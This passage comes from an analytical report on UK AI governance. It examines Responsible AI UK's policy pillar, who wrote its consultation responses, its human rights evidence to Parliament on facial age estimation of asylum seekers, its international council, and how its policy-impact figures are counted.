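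Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine such broad powers and that Britain depends on foreign models. She cites research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The UK had no AI law, so other laws or commercial decisions must explain its 7%. Still, the higher EU figure suggests that regulation can slow adoption as well as encourage it, a drawback that Khareghani doesn't discuss.

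The amendment left much undone. On 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. They found ten gaps, including no general power to inspect models before release, make developers report incidents or stop a dangerous model. They recommended new laws, including a duty on developers to prevent harm. Like Khareghani, they argued that the UK would benefit fully from AI only if people trusted it.

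### "Somewhere in the middle"

Khareghani ends by comparing three approaches. The UK had started with applications of AI, the EU was doing something different, and the US was "looking at the whole thing". She thought it didn't matter where they started, and suspected the answer would be "somewhere in the middle".

A year later that looked like a fair description of the UK. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) judged in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the UK was taking a less cautious approach than the EU but was more willing than the US to address risks. Fong told the parliamentary committee that the UK was in a "mid-Atlantic position".

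The EU and US positions have since changed. The EU's AI Act bans some uses, sets duties for high-risk ones and has separate rules for general-purpose models, although many of the high-risk duties do not yet apply. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as product-safety law that also leaves room for constant experiment. In the US, Khareghani was probably thinking of President Biden's wide-ranging executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) reports that Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September 2026. States have gone further. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. Banta's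 *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (2026) reports that Utah lets companies test AI under tailored state supervision while officials work out what rules are needed.

There has been some convergence, with sandboxes in all three places and growing interest in regulating the most powerful models directly. But in mid-November 2026 the UK had fewer binding rules for developers of frontier models than either the EU or California. The UK's starting point mattered because a plan built around applications left ministers with little legal power over the companies that make the models.

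## Policy work and international roles in Responsible AI UK

Khareghani's team in government drafted policy for ministers to adopt. At RAi UK, she chairs the strand that tries to influence ministers, officials and regulators from outside government. Its main task is policy translation, which means turning research findings into advice, guidance or tools that governments and regulators can use.

### The policy pillar and the working group

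The policy pillar gathers outside views for the programme and shares research findings beyond it. In its first annual report, Responsible AI UK says the pillar led its networking through the 2023 town halls, smaller specialist events and an online seminar series.

The pillar's priorities for 2024/25 were mostly about communication. It planned to make RAi UK better known, explain the projects' findings to policymakers in the UK and abroad, and coordinate public engagement, including creative events and contributions to national surveys. The priorities did not include changing a specific law or piece of guidance, so it is hard to judge whether the pillar succeeded.

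Khareghani also leads AI, Law and Governance, one of four working groups that RAi UK set up in its first year. It is for people who do legal research, support regulators or help the public take part in governing AI. RAi UK said that governments everywhere were still working out how to regulate AI, and that researchers, regulators, lawyers, standards bodies, companies and civil society needed to pool their views.

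The health group, under Dasgupta, had more visible results by the end of that year, including a symposium for 130 people and a network of "AI Champions" in hospitals. The law group's output is harder to find. In June 2026, RAi UK's *Reports* page had 15 responses to consultations and inquiries, none of them in the group's name. A group like this may work mostly in meetings, which produce few written records.

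At the AI Fringe, too, RAi UK mainly brought people together. After the autumn 2023 events, a group of attendees wrote a white paper, and RAi UK made sure it reflected a range of academic views. RAi UK was a partner again in June 2024, when the Fringe held an event linked to the AI summit in Seoul. RAi UK credits this work to its team as a whole.

### Who writes the advice

RAi UK gives much of its formal advice by responding to public consultations. In 2026, it answered the government's call for views on an AI Growth Lab, a proposed sandbox for the whole economy. It invited the leaders of all its projects to comment and combined their replies. They thought a well-designed sandbox could remove regulatory barriers and help regulators learn. Khareghani had praised sandboxes in her 2024 article, but she is not one of the response's nine authors.

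| Document | Named authors |
|---|---|
| Response on the UN's interim report on governing AI | 25, including Kiden, Stein and Ramchurn |
| Response on AI Management Essentials, a government tool for organisations that use AI | Parisio, Kiden, Neff and Ramchurn |
| Response on copyright and AI | 13, including Ramchurn, Neff, Devlin and Parisio |
| Evidence on human rights and AI | 8, with Kiden first |
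| Response on the AI Growth Lab | 9, including Ramchurn, Neff, Parisio and Kiden |
| Three white papers from 2025 | None given in the annual report |

Khareghani is not a named author of any of the 15 responses. Nine came from individual projects rather than from RAi UK as a whole, including seven from Oswald's keystone project on policing and the courts.

RAi UK's website lists three authors for the UN response, but the suggested citation in *Responsible AI Governance* (Kiden, Stahl and colleagues, 2024) lists 25. Khareghani is on neither list.

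It is less clear whether Khareghani contributed to the three white papers, because Responsible AI UK's 2025 annual report describes them without naming individual authors. The first, from July, had co-authors in India, Indonesia, Africa and South America, and criticised the direct transfer of AI rules from rich countries to poorer ones. The October paper covered tools for making AI more transparent and accountable, and built on a workshop with Confiance.ai, a French research programme. Responsible AI UK published the third with the European Trustworthy AI Association, an industry-backed body whose founders include Thales and Safran. The paper drew together lessons from British and European research.

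Other members of the programme have spoken for it in Parliament. Hall and Muffy Calder, who chaired the skills pillar, gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on large language models. Calder and Ramchurn gave evidence to another Lords committee, on AI in weapons, which then appointed Calder its special adviser.

A pillar chair is responsible for the pillar's priorities and for helping researchers reach the right officials. If the pillar does this well, most of the evidence should carry the researchers' names, so the absence of Khareghani's name is not a sign of failure. She may also have commented on drafts or introduced researchers to former colleagues, which an author list wouldn't show. But according to the published record, she led the pillar while other people wrote the advice, so she can't take credit for what the researchers found or argued.

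### From research on young asylum seekers to Parliament

The evidence on human rights is the easiest advice to trace from start to finish. In July 2025 the government announced that it would use facial recognition to estimate the age of asylum seekers whose claim to be under 18 was in doubt. That month the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, opened an inquiry into whether existing law protected people's rights from AI.

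Ingi Iusmen, who studies governance at Southampton, was one of eight people who wrote the evidence that RAi UK sent to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in September 2025. Iusmen had already worked with young asylum seekers on guidelines for taking trauma into account in the asylum process.

The paper explained that the software looks for patterns in a face, such as skin texture, bone structure and the distance between features. Children who have lived through violence, hunger or trauma can show signs of ageing early, so the software might estimate that a 16-year-old is an adult, and officials might then treat the child as one. The paper recommended that the government introduce the technology cautiously rather than ban it, and act in the child's best interests, as the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires.

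Their advice on liability drew on work by another author, Vahid Yazdanpanah, on who is responsible when several people and machines contribute to an outcome. For example, if a developer updates an AI system across the UK and the system then injures someone, a user's settings may have triggered the fault, even though the developer seems the obvious one to blame. The authors wanted the law to consider everyone involved, from design to maintenance, and then establish the cause in each case. They thought insurance or compensation might be enough for minor harm in less critical uses, but that in healthcare or aviation, acting without knowing the consequences should count as a breach of duty.

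Not all of this research came from RAi UK. The cited papers on responsibility date from 2021 to 2023, mostly before the programme began. RAi UK also submitted the evidence jointly with Citizen-Centric AI Systems (CCAIS), a Southampton project with its own UKRI funding.

Sarah Kiden, the first-named author, gave oral evidence on 29 October 2025. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), Alex Sobel MP pressed Kiden for an example of AI protecting human rights. Kiden instead returned to age assessment and said that a system trained on people from sub-Saharan Africa might misjudge someone from the Indian Ocean region. Sobel took this to mean that Kiden had no such example.

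Kiden was more helpful on what the government could do. A buyer can require safeguards from the developer and refuse to buy a system without them. Governments can also force large technology companies to change, as the EU did when it made Apple adopt USB-C chargers. Last, Kiden recommended that technologists and policymakers talk while a system is still an idea, rather than when it is in use.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights held its last evidence session with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 25 February 2026 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). It reported on 14 September and called for a new law with duties at every stage of an AI system's life and a single independent regulator (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

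Some of this matches the evidence from RAi UK, which had also considered the whole life of a system and had criticised the AI Opportunities Action Plan for offering no oversight body and no way to challenge AI decisions. The committee also wanted two bans that RAi UK had not proposed. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that one would cover AI that infers people's emotions and the other would cover very powerful systems that could cause widespread harm and escape human control.

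It is hard to tell how much difference RAi UK made. The Joint Committee on Human Rights received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. At Kiden's session, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute argued more forcefully that the law should make developers manage risks before selling a system. RAi UK probably strengthened a case that several others were making.

The government had two months, until 14 November, to reply to the parliamentary report. On 1 December, Open Rights Group published its *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which campaigners and academics complained to the prime minister that no response had appeared. By then, more than a year had passed since RAi UK sent its evidence. Gina Neff, RAi UK's deputy chief executive, signed the letter as head of a Cambridge research centre.

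### The International Ambassadors Council

RAi UK lists Khareghani's international roles as deputy chair of the council and co-chair of its first meeting. The council is meant to give RAi UK a larger voice abroad, encourage joint work, share good practice and support mentoring.

RAi UK listed 11 members in November 2026, including Hall and Khareghani. The others include Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales; Yi Zeng of Renmin University in China; Abeba Birhane, who runs a laboratory on AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin; and Linda Bonyo, founder of the Lawyers Hub, which works on AI policy in Africa. They also include the head of responsible AI at the Indian company Infosys and two venture capital investors. RAi UK had planned to recruit from governments and regulators too, but no member's main listed post is with either, so the members can advise governments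 but can't commit them to anything.

The first meeting brought together people from China, Australia, the US and India. They wanted to build an international network, with links to the government-backed institutes that test AI for safety, and to produce practical guides that show the value of responsible AI. They also favoured joint testing and open data.

Another theme was that countries should make their AI rules interoperable rather than uniform. Suppose a company wants to sell an applicant-ranking tool in three countries. Under uniform rules, all three would pass the same law. Under interoperable rules, one country could require approval before sale, another could make the company publish its test results, and the third could leave the decision to employers. All three would only have to accept the same method of testing how the tool treats equally qualified men and women. The company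 could run the test once, and each country would decide what result was good enough.

Interoperability is more realistic than expecting countries with different legal systems to pass identical laws. It also fits RAi UK's July 2025 white paper, since poorer countries could use a shared test without adopting all of a rich country's rules. In her 2024 article, Khareghani suspected that national approaches would end up "somewhere in the middle", but interoperability could work even if they remained different.

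Shared tests have limits, though. If a country bans software that reads applicants' emotions, a good test result won't make it legal there. A tool that is fair to British applicants may be unfair to Indian ones, so some countries would want tests on their own populations. Governments would also have to decide whose results to trust. That decision is political, especially between the US and China, although the council hoped to find "apolitical" areas to work in.

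According to RAi UK's 2025 report, written before the event, members planned to meet in Delhi in February 2026 to continue work on a roadmap, set up a group to produce white papers and agree a global agenda. The timing was probably deliberate, because Delhi hosted an international AI summit that month. The November membership list doesn't show whether the meeting took place or led to anything.

### What the impact figures count

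RAi UK's 2025 report records 36 influences on policy by August 2025. The figure comes from Researchfish, an online system researchers use to report the outcomes of their grants to funders. Its policy category covers activities such as giving evidence to a government review or sitting on an advisory committee, and results such as a citation in official guidance. A submission that nobody used could therefore count the same as one that changed a law.

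RAi UK sent its human rights evidence after the count closed, but the case shows how researchers could reasonably have recorded several influences from one inquiry before the committee had recommended anything. Kiden's appearance in Parliament features in both RAi UK's annual report and CCAIS's news, and Oswald's project sent the same inquiry a separate submission.

RAi UK's descriptions of its projects have the same weakness. The projects may well have changed decisions, but the descriptions don't show which ones. RAi UK credits Oswald's project with "exceptional policy influence", but supports this mainly with a list of the bodies that received the team's evidence. It also says that a MusicRAI policy brief directly informed regulatory strategy, but doesn't identify the strategy.

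The 36 influences came from RAi UK's whole research community, so they don't measure the policy pillar's work or Khareghani's. RAi UK also reports that 75% of its policy activity in 2024/25 concerned national policymaking in the UK, but it doesn't give the number of activities. The percentage shows where the programme directed its effort and doesn't measure the results.

Activity, such as meetings, is easier to count than influence on policy, because policy may take years to change and officials rarely say whose advice persuaded them. A better measure would start with a specific recommendation. An independent evaluator could compare the draft AI Management Essentials tool with any later version, check who had asked for each change and interview the officials responsible. The evaluator could also find out how many police forces use the AI accountability toolkit that Akhgar's team made for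 them, and whether any force has changed or abandoned an AI system as a result.
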